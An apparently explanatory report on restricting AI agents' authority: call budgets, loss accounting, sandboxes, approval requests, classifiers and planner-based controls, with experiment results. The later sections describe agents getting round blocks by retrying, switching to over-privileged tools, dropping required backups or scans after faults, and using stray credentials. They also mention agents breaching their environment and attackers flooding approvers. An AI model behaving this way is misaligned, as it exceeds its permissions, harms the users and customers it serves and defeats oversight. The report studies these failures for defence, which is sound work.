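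A delay is of little use if nobody knows about it. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains how UniSuper, an Australian customer, lost a private cloud. Google's operators left one field blank when they set it up, and the system filled in a fixed term of one year. When the year ended, the system deleted the private cloud without notifying UniSuper, because it sent notices only for deletions that customers had requested. UniSuper couldn't use the year to object because it didn't know about the deletion. Backups in a separate storage service helped it recover.

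### How permitted steps add up

With `retire_account`, the agent can archive every customer one call at a time. If its dormancy rule had matched 12,000 accounts instead of 1,200, the agent would have carried out a mass closure that nobody had approved, even though each call was valid and reversible.

A reversible step by the agent can also lead to an irreversible one by another program. Suppose a nightly job erases any account that has been archived for 30 days. The agent has no deletion tool, so it archives the 14 accounts, which anyone at the shop can reverse. A month later, the job deletes them under its own credential. The agent's tools, its login, and the job all worked as designed. A designer who rates archiving as reversible therefore has to check what other programs do with archived accounts.

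Many agents can also make small, permitted changes at the same time. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents at a company that could tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000. When a price alert made buying attractive to all of them at once, every order passed its own check, but the total loss averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. With a thousand agents, it reached 48 times the limit.

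Agents given the same information tend to act alike. In public test records, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that a single planted instruction produced the same outside effect in an average of 84% of the runs that encountered it. If the shop divided its accounts among ten agents that use the same rule for dormancy, a second agent's agreement would be poor evidence that an account was dormant.

### Limits on calls, totals and results

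A call budget stops a runaway job. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes budgets as a mechanical point at which an agent must stop, pass the problem to a person or roll back. Zhang adds that a budget limits how much permitted work may run but does not authorise any of it. Counting calls fails when one call can do a lot, as with a bulk archive, or when an attacker can split a large payment into many small ones across several agents.

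A limit on totals handles splitting better. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's system keeps one account for the whole company and charges to it the loss likely to remain from each action after any recovery. In their simulation, the system counted 52% of each order's value as lost, a share that the actual loss exceeds only 5% of the time. Before an order goes out, the system reserves that amount, or refuses the order if the total would pass the limit. None of 300 simulated runs exceeded the limit. When attackers split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders, checking each order separately let all of it through, while the shared account let through $459,000.

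The result depends on correct prices. When the system charged half the proper amount, 32% of runs exceeded the limit, and this rose to 77% when attackers passed off final transfers as refundable. Resetting the budget at intervals also let attackers spread a campaign over three periods, and 72% of it got through. With a simpler circuit breaker, which stops everything once losses reach the limit, losses reached 2.2 times the limit when they were reported late.

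None of these limits would protect the 14 customers, because a budget large enough for 1,200 correct refunds also allows 1,186 correct ones and 14 wrong ones.

Slowing the job down can help if somebody reports a problem. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes an attempt at Google to send one rack of machines for disk erasure, in which a faulty query sent every machine in the company's content delivery network. Google's automation now requests approval from a central service before making such changes. The service can cap the number of machines affected per hour, and it can stop approving a type of change after recent ones have caused trouble. If the shop closed 100 accounts an hour and a customer complained after two hours, it would have closed two or three of the 14 by then, on average. After 12 hours without a complaint, it would have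 closed all 14.

A check on the resulting state tests the state an action would produce. In 2017, an Amazon employee mistyped a command and removed far more servers than intended, which took down a major storage service. AWS then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would leave a subsystem below its minimum capacity (*Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, 2017). A similar minimum on the shop's active accounts would catch a mass closure but not 14 mistakes in a job of the expected size.

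The shop needs a more specific condition, namely that no closed account may have an active standing order:

```sql
SELECT c.id
FROM customers c JOIN standing_orders s ON s.customer_id = c.id
WHERE c.status = 'closed' AND s.active;
```

This query returns all 14 accounts because it checks for standing orders, which the agent overlooked. However, somebody has to think of standing orders beforehand, and the query would still miss a customer who is active in some other way, such as by ordering over the telephone.

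### Combining the mechanisms

The shop can use all four mechanisms, in an order that leaves as little as possible for a person to check:

1. Remove what the task never needs. The agent gets no tool for deleting records or running free-form queries. The login behind its tools has no right to delete, and its environment contains no other credentials.
2. Narrow the rest. The closing and refund tools accept only an account number from the list. Refunds go to the owner's original payment method, up to the balance, and the email tool uses a fixed template. The harness allows one of each per account and $48,000 of refunds in total.
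3. Make changes recoverable. The harness saves each account's earlier status where the agent cannot reach it, and the nightly job skips these accounts until an employee confirms them.
4. Hold what remains. Closures run immediately because the shop can reverse them, while refunds and emails wait for approval.

Holding comes last because it takes human attention, which, as Eisenach and colleagues observe, does not scale the way models and code do. A shop that started with holding would make its reviewer look for stray deletions among thousands of entries. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for running several agents at once, divides its tools in a similar way. Most tools come with a script that reverses their effects, but email and payments have none, so the system rejects those calls until every agent ahead in the queue has finished.

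The shop runs the job again. The agent closes 1,200 accounts, and the harness queues 1,200 refunds and 1,200 emails. Before the reviewer sees the queue, the harness runs the query for standing orders and finds the 14 accounts. It reopens them and cancels their refunds and emails. The reviewer approves the rest, and the shop pays out $47,440 and sends 1,186 emails. The 14 customers could not log in for a few minutes. Running the query on the agent's list before closing any accounts would have prevented this.

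If nobody had thought of the query, the reviewer would probably have approved everything. The shop would have refunded $560 that belonged to the customers anyway, sent 14 wrong emails and perhaps missed some deliveries. But the combination would still have limited the damage, because all 14 records would still exist and the nightly job would not erase them without an employee's confirmation.

### Where the layers conflict

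Holding the emails also delays customers' chance to object. In the combined design, the 14 customers get the email only after the reviewer has approved their refunds. The shop can solve this by first sending every owner a notice that their account will close in 14 days unless they reply, then closing only the accounts of those who don't. The notice cannot be recalled either, but a mistaken one does little harm.

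Expiry times can also conflict with holding. If the agent's refund token lasts two hours and the reviewer approves the batch after a weekend, a system that rechecks authority before acting, as Zhang's does, will reject every refund. The shop could give the sending program its own longer-lived credential, but that program would then become part of the trusted base and would have to accept only approved entries.

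Undoing a job can require powers that the first step took away from the agent. The agent's handle can close accounts but not reopen them, and the shop probably wouldn't want an agent to charge customers' cards, so the harness or an employee must hold those powers. The saved data must also outlast the approval, because the shop may not learn of the 14 mistakes until weeks later. *CoAgent* instead clears its undo data when an agent's session commits, on the grounds that nobody will need to undo anything after that.

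The hardest conflict is between keeping data and a legal duty to erase it. Under European data protection law, customers can ask a company to delete their personal data, and the European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) describes this as one of the rights people use most often. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, a company has one month to respond, or up to three for complex or numerous requests. If the shop hides deleted records for 30 days and then keeps 14 nightly backups, a copy remains for 44 days.

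Regulators differ on whether that is acceptable. In its guidance, the ICO, the British regulator, generally lets data stay in backups until the company overwrites them on schedule, provided the company puts the data "beyond use" and tells the customer what will happen to it. ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups* quotes a bulletin in which the Polish regulator requires deletion from backups as well.

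The shop therefore needs a tool that can erase data permanently, which is dangerous in itself. Atlassian's script had one mode that marked data for deletion and another that deleted it permanently, for legal compliance. According to a company statement quoted by TechRadar (2022), the engineers ran the script in the wrong mode and with the wrong list. The shop should put permanent erasure in a separate tool, with a credential that the agent never receives, and have an employee confirm each request. It also needs to keep a list of erased account numbers outside the backups. Otherwise, restoring a backup to recover the 14 customers' data could also restore the data of someone who had asked the shop to erase it.

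## How much useful work is lost?

The shop's agent can do all its work without an erasure tool, because closing accounts never requires one. An agent that repairs software or sets up servers gets more varied tasks, and nobody can list in advance every operation those tasks will need. If a designer removes an operation that a task depends on, the agent fails the task. Even when the agent can still finish, restrictions can add model calls, approvals and programming work.

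### A coding agent without a shell

The most direct measurement comes from L3M, the harness that gives each agent only the authority a human has granted. Eisenach and colleagues ran it on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which gives an agent an instruction and an isolated software environment, then tests the environment's final state. Claude Opus 5 attempted each task three times in each configuration, with 75 minutes per attempt.

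In the restricted configurations, the agent had no shell, so it could not run arbitrary commands. It had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or whose scope a human had limited in advance.

| Configuration | Tasks solved within three attempts | Text tokens per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission checks off | 59.5% | 4.43 million |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 7.70 million |
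| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 7.74 million |
| L3M without a shell or agent-written tools | 24.3% | 6.17 million |

Removing the shell reduced the share of solved tasks from 41.7% to 27.0%, a loss of about a third. The number of successful attempts fell from 34 to 18, a loss of almost half. The two measures differ because a task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts, and without the shell the agent succeeded less consistently on the tasks it could solve. A user who runs each job only once would see the larger loss.

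The sample is small. The 27.0% is 10 of 37 tasks, and the 41.7% fits 15 of 36, which suggests that one task dropped out of that count. The difference is about five tasks. If the shell made no difference and the two groups of tasks were independent, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in five. A single task accounts for most of the benefit of agent-written tools, 2.7 percentage points.

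The gap between L3M with a shell and Claude Code has other causes. Eisenach and colleagues had not tuned L3M's instructions or tool descriptions, whereas Claude Code is a mature product. The two made almost the same number of model calls per successful attempt, but L3M used 74% more tokens. The tasks also favoured Claude Code, because Eisenach and colleagues picked ones it had finished in a median time of an hour or less in an earlier public run. Some of the gap may still come from restrictions, since Claude Code's shell could reach the internet, which L3M's standard shell tool cannot do.

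The 27.0% also doesn't measure how much work is lost by ruling out only irreversible actions, because L3M treats every shell command as irreversible, even a harmless one. A designer could instead let the agent use the shell in a disposable copy of its environment and discard the copy after a mistake. This would probably lose fewer tasks, but Eisenach and colleagues did not test it.

### Why customer service loses less

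TACIT, which checks an agent's programs with a compiler before running them, had much better results. Odersky and colleagues compared it with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They ran each task ten times and averaged the results.

| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, TACIT | Retail, tool calls | Retail, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
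| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

TACIT did better in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 points. Odersky and colleagues attribute this to clearer descriptions of what each operation returns and to the compiler's error messages. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax's success rate fell from 43.3% to 41.7% with TACIT, a difference of about five problems. The researchers suspect that agents find shell work less natural to express through TACIT's library.

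These results are compatible with L3M's because the two experiments made different changes. On τ²-bench, Odersky and colleagues turned each existing tool, including the one that cancels a reservation, into one typed method. The agent could still do everything it could do before, so the test measured how much useful work is lost when an agent has to write checked programs. L3M's agent, by contrast, lost a tool that can run almost any program.

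The amount of work lost also depends on how well a designer can predict which operations a job requires. An airline knows what its service desk does, such as searching for flights and changing or cancelling bookings. A designer can write a method for each operation, and the desk would probably refuse most requests outside that list anyway. A programmer fixing a bug, however, may need to run a test, install a library or inspect a running process, often choosing each step based on the result of the last. Leaving out any of these operations blocks every task that needs it.

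Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues measured how much harder open-ended work is to plan in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). CaMeL writes its whole plan before reading any untrusted material. They adapted it to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Plans averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches for AgentDojo's fixed tools, compared with 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches for computer use, where the planning model could not see the screen and had to prepare for each state the screen might be in.

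Clicks are also hard to restrict. A `send_email` tool only sends email, but a click can log a user in or delete data, depending on what is under the pointer. A policy that checks only the tool's name and arguments cannot tell these clicks apart.

### What CaMeL and its successors lose

Foerster and colleagues tested their version of CaMeL on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62 (57%) of the 109 tasks it had solved without CaMeL when it could try five plans and count the best one, but only 31 with a single plan. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CaMeL, since a second run without it would probably not have solved all 109 either.

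Much of the loss came from how the planner worked. With a generic prompt, a smaller model solved 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts. With the same restriction on the agent's authority, the model solved 35 when Foerster and colleagues told the planner to observe the screen, check its assumptions and only then act.

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) again used fixed tools, running CaMeL with four 2026 models on AgentDojo's 21 tasks for the messaging service Slack. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks, depending on the model, with its data policies turned off, and 4 to 6 with them on. Their own system, ELBA, lets an agent read data and adapt its plan while a type checker and run-time checks enforce the policy. It completed 14 to 18 tasks without policies and 8 to 10 with them.

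The policies did not seem worth the lost work against the benchmark's standard attacks, because all the models resisted all 105 attacks even without them. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case by making every part of ELBA obey any attacker's instruction it read. In 735 runs per model, 16% to 42% of attacks succeeded without the policies, and none succeeded with them. The policies reduced the number of completed tasks by 33% to 44%.

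These policies control where data may go, which affects nearly every task that involves reading a message and replying to it. A rule that blocked only deletion would probably prevent much less useful work in Slack. The loss therefore depends on which restriction a designer chooses, as well as on whether software enforces it.

Reported losses are smaller for other systems. *Bounded Agents* (2026) measured a drop of 8.6 percentage points on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a simulated human approving calls that had failed only the approval condition. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), agents completed all 97 of AgentDojo's harmless tasks with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task. Its approvers were also simulated, so neither result includes the time a real person would spend or the mistakes they might make.

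### Extra model calls and delay

A restriction can make each success more expensive without changing the success rate. Eisenach and colleagues measured this for L3M, in which a second model reviews shell commands. Any commands still in dispute after review were either approved or rejected automatically.

| Review of shell commands | Tasks solved within three attempts | Model calls per successful attempt | Minutes per successful attempt |
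|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 53.2 | 25.4 |
| Disagreements approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 30.4 |
| Disagreements rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 | 28.1 |

With only 37 tasks, the differences in success are too small to draw conclusions from. Eisenach and colleagues report that review increased model calls by about 85% and tokens by about 50% per attempt, although a cheaper model did the reviewing. Among successful attempts, the number of calls roughly doubled. Reviewed commands took a median of 8.6 seconds longer.

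Most of this effort went into commands that ran anyway. The two models eventually agreed that about 90% of the commands were safe. They replaced about 6% with a safer tool, and the agent withdrew another 2% after an objection. A human would have had to judge only the 2.4% on which the models failed to agree. Because the test contained no planned attacks, it measures how much effort review takes but not how much harm review prevents.

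Fixed checks usually add less overhead. TACIT's compiler takes less than a second, and on τ²-bench between 0.32% and 7.93% of programs needed another attempt. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent on computer tasks. A related system, Fides, used 29.6 times as many because it sends the whole history back to the planning model at every step. The way a designer builds a restriction can therefore affect token use more than the restriction itself.

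### Work for programmers

To build a restricted interface for an agent, a company with 40 tools would need about 680 lines of code at the rate Mohammadi and colleagues measured for Atomix. The most laborious of the older methods they tested would need about 2,000 lines, which is still not a large project.

Most of the difficulty is in describing each tool's effects correctly, which line counts don't measure. Mohammadi and colleagues have published tests for some errors in these descriptions but have not yet built an automatic checker.

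TACIT takes more work at the start, because somebody who knows an experimental part of Scala has to write its shared library. The airline and retail interfaces took a few hundred lines each, comparable to the tool schemas they replaced. A company with stable operations can spread that work over thousands of jobs, unlike a programmer who gives an agent a different kind of task each day.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and any task that requires network access breaks the isolation.

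### What people do with approval requests

Asking a person for approval is the easiest restriction to add, since it needs no list of permitted operations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the program's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests they examine plans more closely than single commands.

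Many users turn off some or all of the requests. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and about 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that let some shell commands run without a request. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program, which permits almost anything, including deletion.

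Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a model that judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

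The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than the owner of a live database. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify making the classifier the default. These two concerns don't explain the decline over a session as easily. That decline matters for the shop, because an employee who has to approve 1,200 emails one at a time will still have most of them left after the fiftieth request.

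*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had allowed every action in advance in 80 of these cases, and in 31 the approval request did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code the file contains.

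Researchers disagree about how to interpret users' repeated approval of an agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that it may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, not growing trust. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) complicate that explanation, because experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them seem to have replaced approval of each step with general supervision. That can work for a long editing job, but an interruption comes too late to stop a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS.

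Fewer approval requests help only if the remaining ones cover the dangerous actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* also tested an attacker who floods the approver with requests. Against a simulated approver, the attack always succeeded when the system didn't limit requests. In most designs with limits, it succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

### Narrow interfaces or case-by-case judgment

Designers disagree about how to respond to these losses. Some prefer a narrow interface enforced by ordinary code, even though they lose the tasks it excludes. Others would give the agent a general interface and have a model or a person judge each risky action.

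Zhou and colleagues argue for fixed limits. A correct check may block many legitimate actions, but it never allows an action that its policy forbids, however persuasive an attacker's text is. They note that OpenAI's automated attack system consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences, so a model's good record against known attacks may not last. Odersky and colleagues add that companies will soon run hundreds or thousands of agents with little supervision, and that even simple mistakes are then likely to cause serious trouble.

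The argument is stronger when agents take many actions. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a year and one in a thousand contains a dangerous command. A classifier that catches 89% of these commands would let 110 through, and reviewers who performed like Anthropic's testers would let 864 through. Removing the operations behind all of these commands would prevent any of them from running.

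That last condition is the argument's weak point, because a designer has to foresee each dangerous operation. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule-based gate for agents with broad powers. Together with a sandbox, it cut successful attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%, and its decisions used no model tokens. But the gate covers only what its designers can list, and it wrongly refused 20.4% of legitimate requests, or 11.1% after a review of individual cases.

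The same paper tested Claude Opus 5 with written instructions alone. The model stopped only one of 30 legitimate requests, but it allowed 53 of 59 attempts to get around the rules. The gate refused more legitimate requests than the model did but allowed fewer of these attempts. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different cases.

Anthropic argues for using a classifier to judge whether the user authorised an action, based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. A fixed rule could hardly match that rate on open-ended work, because the harm a command can do depends on the project. For example, pushing code to a team's private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one may expose trade secrets.

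The strongest practical argument on this side is that people turn protection off when it blocks too much, as already happens in a quarter of Claude Code sessions. A classifier that catches most dangerous actions protects those users better than a strict sandbox they have disabled. This argument is weaker in a company where employees cannot change the permissions an administrator sets.

In an early test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Anthropic calls this an improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who read every request. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

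OpenAI combines the two approaches. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a sandbox that determines where its coding agent can write and whether it can reach the network. The agent works freely inside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that approves or denies each action that would cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI says that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval, and that the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions got through.

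The dispute matters most for general coding agents and much less for the shop. Closing accounts, paying refunds and sending emails are known operations, so the shop can use a narrow interface and lose almost no work. A software company can give its agent a shell in a disposable environment, keep live credentials out of it, and rely on the model's judgment only for requests that reach outside that environment. No published test compares this arrangement with an unrestricted shell on the same tasks, so how much work it loses is unknown.

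### Tasks that have to destroy something

Neither approach easily handles a user who really wants something deleted. If the interface has no delete operation, the agent fails every such request. If Odersky and colleagues had removed the cancellation method, TACIT's airline agent would have failed every customer who wanted to cancel a flight. None of the benchmarks in this section reports deletion tasks separately, so their averages don't show how large this loss would be.

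A general interface can carry out the request, but software then has to work out what the user meant. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work in a software project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic wants the classifier to block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

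The classifier usually identifies such actions as dangerous. Anthropic found that most of the classifier's misses came from errors in judging whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the agent's tool calls, not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

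A designer can often recover part of the lost work with a narrower destructive tool. A tool for deleting old branches, for example, could accept only branches whose work is already in the main version, show the user the exact list, and keep a record for 30 days so an employee could restore them. Each kind of deletion takes programming time to support, so this makes sense for requests that come up often.

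When a deletion must be permanent and the shop leaves it to an employee, the agent can still find the records and prepare the request. The employee then spends a few minutes on each request, which is practical for five requests a week but not for five thousand.

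## Do agents find other routes to a blocked operation?

An agent with no tool for deleting a record can pass the request to an employee or look for another way to finish the job itself. Such attempts, often described as "getting around" a restriction, include four kinds of behaviour, and an interface designer has much more control over some than others.

### Four kinds of detour

Suppose the shop's agent tries to refund customer C-20417 and the call does not go through.

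| Detour | What the agent does | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying | Sends the same refund again | Make repetition harmless, with a fixed key for each refund and a limit on uses |
| Using another permitted tool | Pays the customer through a general payment tool | Remove the second tool, or apply the same conditions to both |
| Using authority left within reach | Finds the payment provider's password in a file and uses it | Keep the password out of the agent's environment, or narrow what it permits |
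| Breaching the boundary | Leaves the environment meant to contain it | Very little through tool definitions; the sandbox and network have to hold |

Retrying is often the right response to an outage, but it does harm when the first call worked and only the reply was lost. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether agents reuse the original idempotency key in that situation. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions when a second, unneeded key was labeled "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when that key was labeled "Alternative key string". Two related models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. Luna's sensitivity to the label is one more reason for the harness to build the key itself.

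The PocketOS agent's use of a stray token is an example of an agent gaining authority from a credential left where it could access it. Whoever stores the credentials has to keep them out of the agent's reach, because improving its tool list doesn't remove that access.

Agents have also crossed boundaries meant to contain them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines. Tool definitions cannot prevent such a breach because they govern only the calls that pass through them. They also can't help when users switch off the checks.

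Most controlled experiments concern the second kind of detour, where the agent turns to another tool that it is allowed to use.

### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. An agent can complete each task with any of six tools. Three are ordinary, and three have broader powers or skip safeguards. For example, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the employee database. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call to the same tool succeeds. The other three tools always work.

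Yang and colleagues counted the tasks in which an agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 stayed below 10%. Failures made the behaviour more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

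In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark on eight models. For three small models, they added a control in which no tool failed. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks in the control, compared with 56.6% when the ordinary tools failed at first. For a larger Qwen model, the rates were 6.1% in the control and 63.4% with failures. Llama 3.1 8B used powerful tools in 12.9% of tasks in both conditions.

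The original measure also misses a common case, in which an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. When Parkinson and colleagues counted every use of a powerful tool, the rate rose from 18.0% to 87.3% for Kimi K2.5, but only from 1.5% to 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude usually tried each of the three ordinary tools once, then stopped and reported the errors. It therefore completed only 19.9% of the tasks, but many users would prefer an error report to an unnecessary change made with administrator rights.

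ToolPrivBench shows what agents do when a route is broken, not when someone has deliberately blocked it. Its scenarios exclude errors such as "Permission denied". The agents were allowed to use all six tools, so choosing a powerful one broke no rule unless the researchers had added an instruction against it. Removing the powerful tools would have prevented all of these choices without making any task impossible.

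### When a protective step fails

A substitution can do more harm when the agent drops a safeguard the task required. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 task templates, four each for changing files, uploading files and querying databases. Each template required a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a report before uploading it.

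Seven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba worked through the templates under three conditions: no faults, random faults, and faults aimed at the protective step. Ma and colleagues judged the 756 runs by what happened to the files, uploads and queries rather than by the agents' reports. The table covers the runs that ended normally.

| Condition | Ran without the required protection | Dropped protection after a fault |
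|---|---|---|
| No faults | 84 of 251 (33.5%) | None possible |
| Random faults | 37.2% of 247 | 9 of 247 (3.6%) |
| Faults in the protective step | 49.4% of 249 | 41 of 249 (16.5%) |

Random faults hit the protective step less often, which explains part of the difference between 9 and 41. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the task, so a test that checked only the final result would have recorded those 39 as successes.

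The agents also ran without protection in a third of the runs with no faults, which can't be a detour because nothing was blocked. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped protection after a fault, but it had skipped the protective step from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs. The two models therefore look equally safe if only the right-hand column is considered.

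A second experiment, with four models and 1,296 runs, varied how long the fault lasted and what the agent learned about it. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped protection in 7 of 36 runs when the protective step failed once, 16 when it failed up to twice, and 20 when it failed up to three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend, dropping protection in 13, 10 and 11 runs respectively.

The wording of the error made little difference overall. Agents dropped protection in 43 of 143 runs when the tool reported a failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete result, and 48 of 142 when it reported an unknown outcome. In some runs, agents could use a verification tool to check signed evidence of whether the protection was in place. In 68 runs, they went ahead without protection after this tool correctly reported that it was missing.

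These rates should not be applied to the strongest models of late 2026, because most of the seven models are considerably older. The rates also vary so widely between models that an average is a poor guide to any one model.

### Checking the effect instead of the expected path

Suppose the shop wants a saved copy of each account before the agent closes it, so it instructs the agent to call `save_status` and then `close_account`. If `save_status` fails, the agent can still call `close_account`, or use a bulk tool that the instructions don't mention. A safeguard that is only a step in the instructions doesn't work if the agent departs from them.

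The shop can instead put the check in the code that changes a customer's row. That code blocks the change unless a copy of the row's current contents exists. The check applies whichever tool the agent calls, and the agent can still make the copy another way if `save_status` is down.

ARGUS, the defence that Ma and colleagues built, works on this principle:

1. The operator writes down the conditions for each sensitive effect. Neither a failed tool nor a new plan from the agent can remove a condition.
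2. ARGUS ties evidence to a particular resource. A scan counts only for the exact contents and destination of one upload, so editing the file makes the scan invalid. For a backup, ARGUS looks for an identical copy of the original, not for a record that the backup tool ran.
3. If the agent proposes a new sequence of steps, ARGUS can try it without touching the live data. It accepts copying a file and then changing it. It rejects the same steps in the opposite order, because the copy would contain the changed version.
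4. Immediately before each effect, ARGUS checks the conditions again, even if it has already approved the plan.

Ma and colleagues tested ARGUS with four models in a separate experiment of 864 runs, half of them with faults in the protective step. All 97 violations occurred in the third of runs that had no enforcement, and the other 576 runs had no violations. Ma and colleagues point out that a correctly built gate should produce this result, so it does not show that ARGUS would cover every route in a live system. ARGUS does not check effects that the agent can cause through an unregistered tool.

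The conditions also have to include current permission for the operation. In 112 scripted tests, that permission was out of date or ARGUS could not confirm it. A version that did not recheck permission let all 112 operations through, and one that rechecked it rejected them all.

To block the second kind of detour, the shop therefore has to find every tool that can close an account or move money. That list is finite for the shop, but it is much harder to compile for an agent with a shell.

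### Whether to explain a refusal

Once a check has blocked a call, the harness must return something to the agent, and designers disagree about how much it should contain.

In *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026), a model plans a set of tool calls, and a separate software gate decides which may run. A blocked call returns the same generic error as a broken tool. Guerin and Guerin argue that an agent under an attacker's influence could otherwise learn the limits from each refusal. But when a step fails, KAIJU has a model repair the plan, for example by choosing a different tool. Because that model gets the same error in both cases, KAIJU may routinely respond to a refusal by trying another route. The gate checks the replacement call too, but this is safe only if the gate covers every tool that could cause the same effect.

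*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) does the opposite. It intercepts the requests that an agent's programs make to the operating system, such as a request to open a file, and a separate model judges those that no fixed rule or earlier decision covers. A denied request fails with a permission error. The harness then adds a list of the denied requests to the tool's result, so the agent can understand the error and avoid causing it again.

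| | KAIJU | AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent learns | That a step failed | Which requests the judging model denied |
| What the tests compared | KAIJU and an ordinary agent loop | AgentBouncer, an unprotected agent and other defences |
| Main results | 15.7% of 127 research questions correct, against 12.6%; faster on complex queries | Successful attacks down from 99.41% to 10.59% of 340; tasks solved without an attack 72.94%, against 71.47% |
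| Tested with the feedback changed? | No | No |

Neither set of results isolates the effect of the feedback. KAIJU's tests measured speed, completion and accuracy, so the claim that hiding reasons prevents probing is supported only by argument. Joos and Pradel tried removing or replacing the judging model, but not withholding the list of denials.

AgentBouncer's results show that many detours are harmless. When it wrongly denied a request during legitimate work, the tool call still succeeded more than 90% of the time, because ordinary programs often have a fallback. For instance, the command that lists files prints a user's ID number if it cannot look up the name.

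*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback. It tested five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks behind the same gate. In one version, a blocked call returned only a statement that it had not run. In the other, the message also named the broken rule and gave a hint about how to comply.

| Measure | Bare refusal | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
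| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Blocked actions that the agent later corrected | 34 | 48 |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs in which a judging model found a broken policy | 5.6% | 6.5% |

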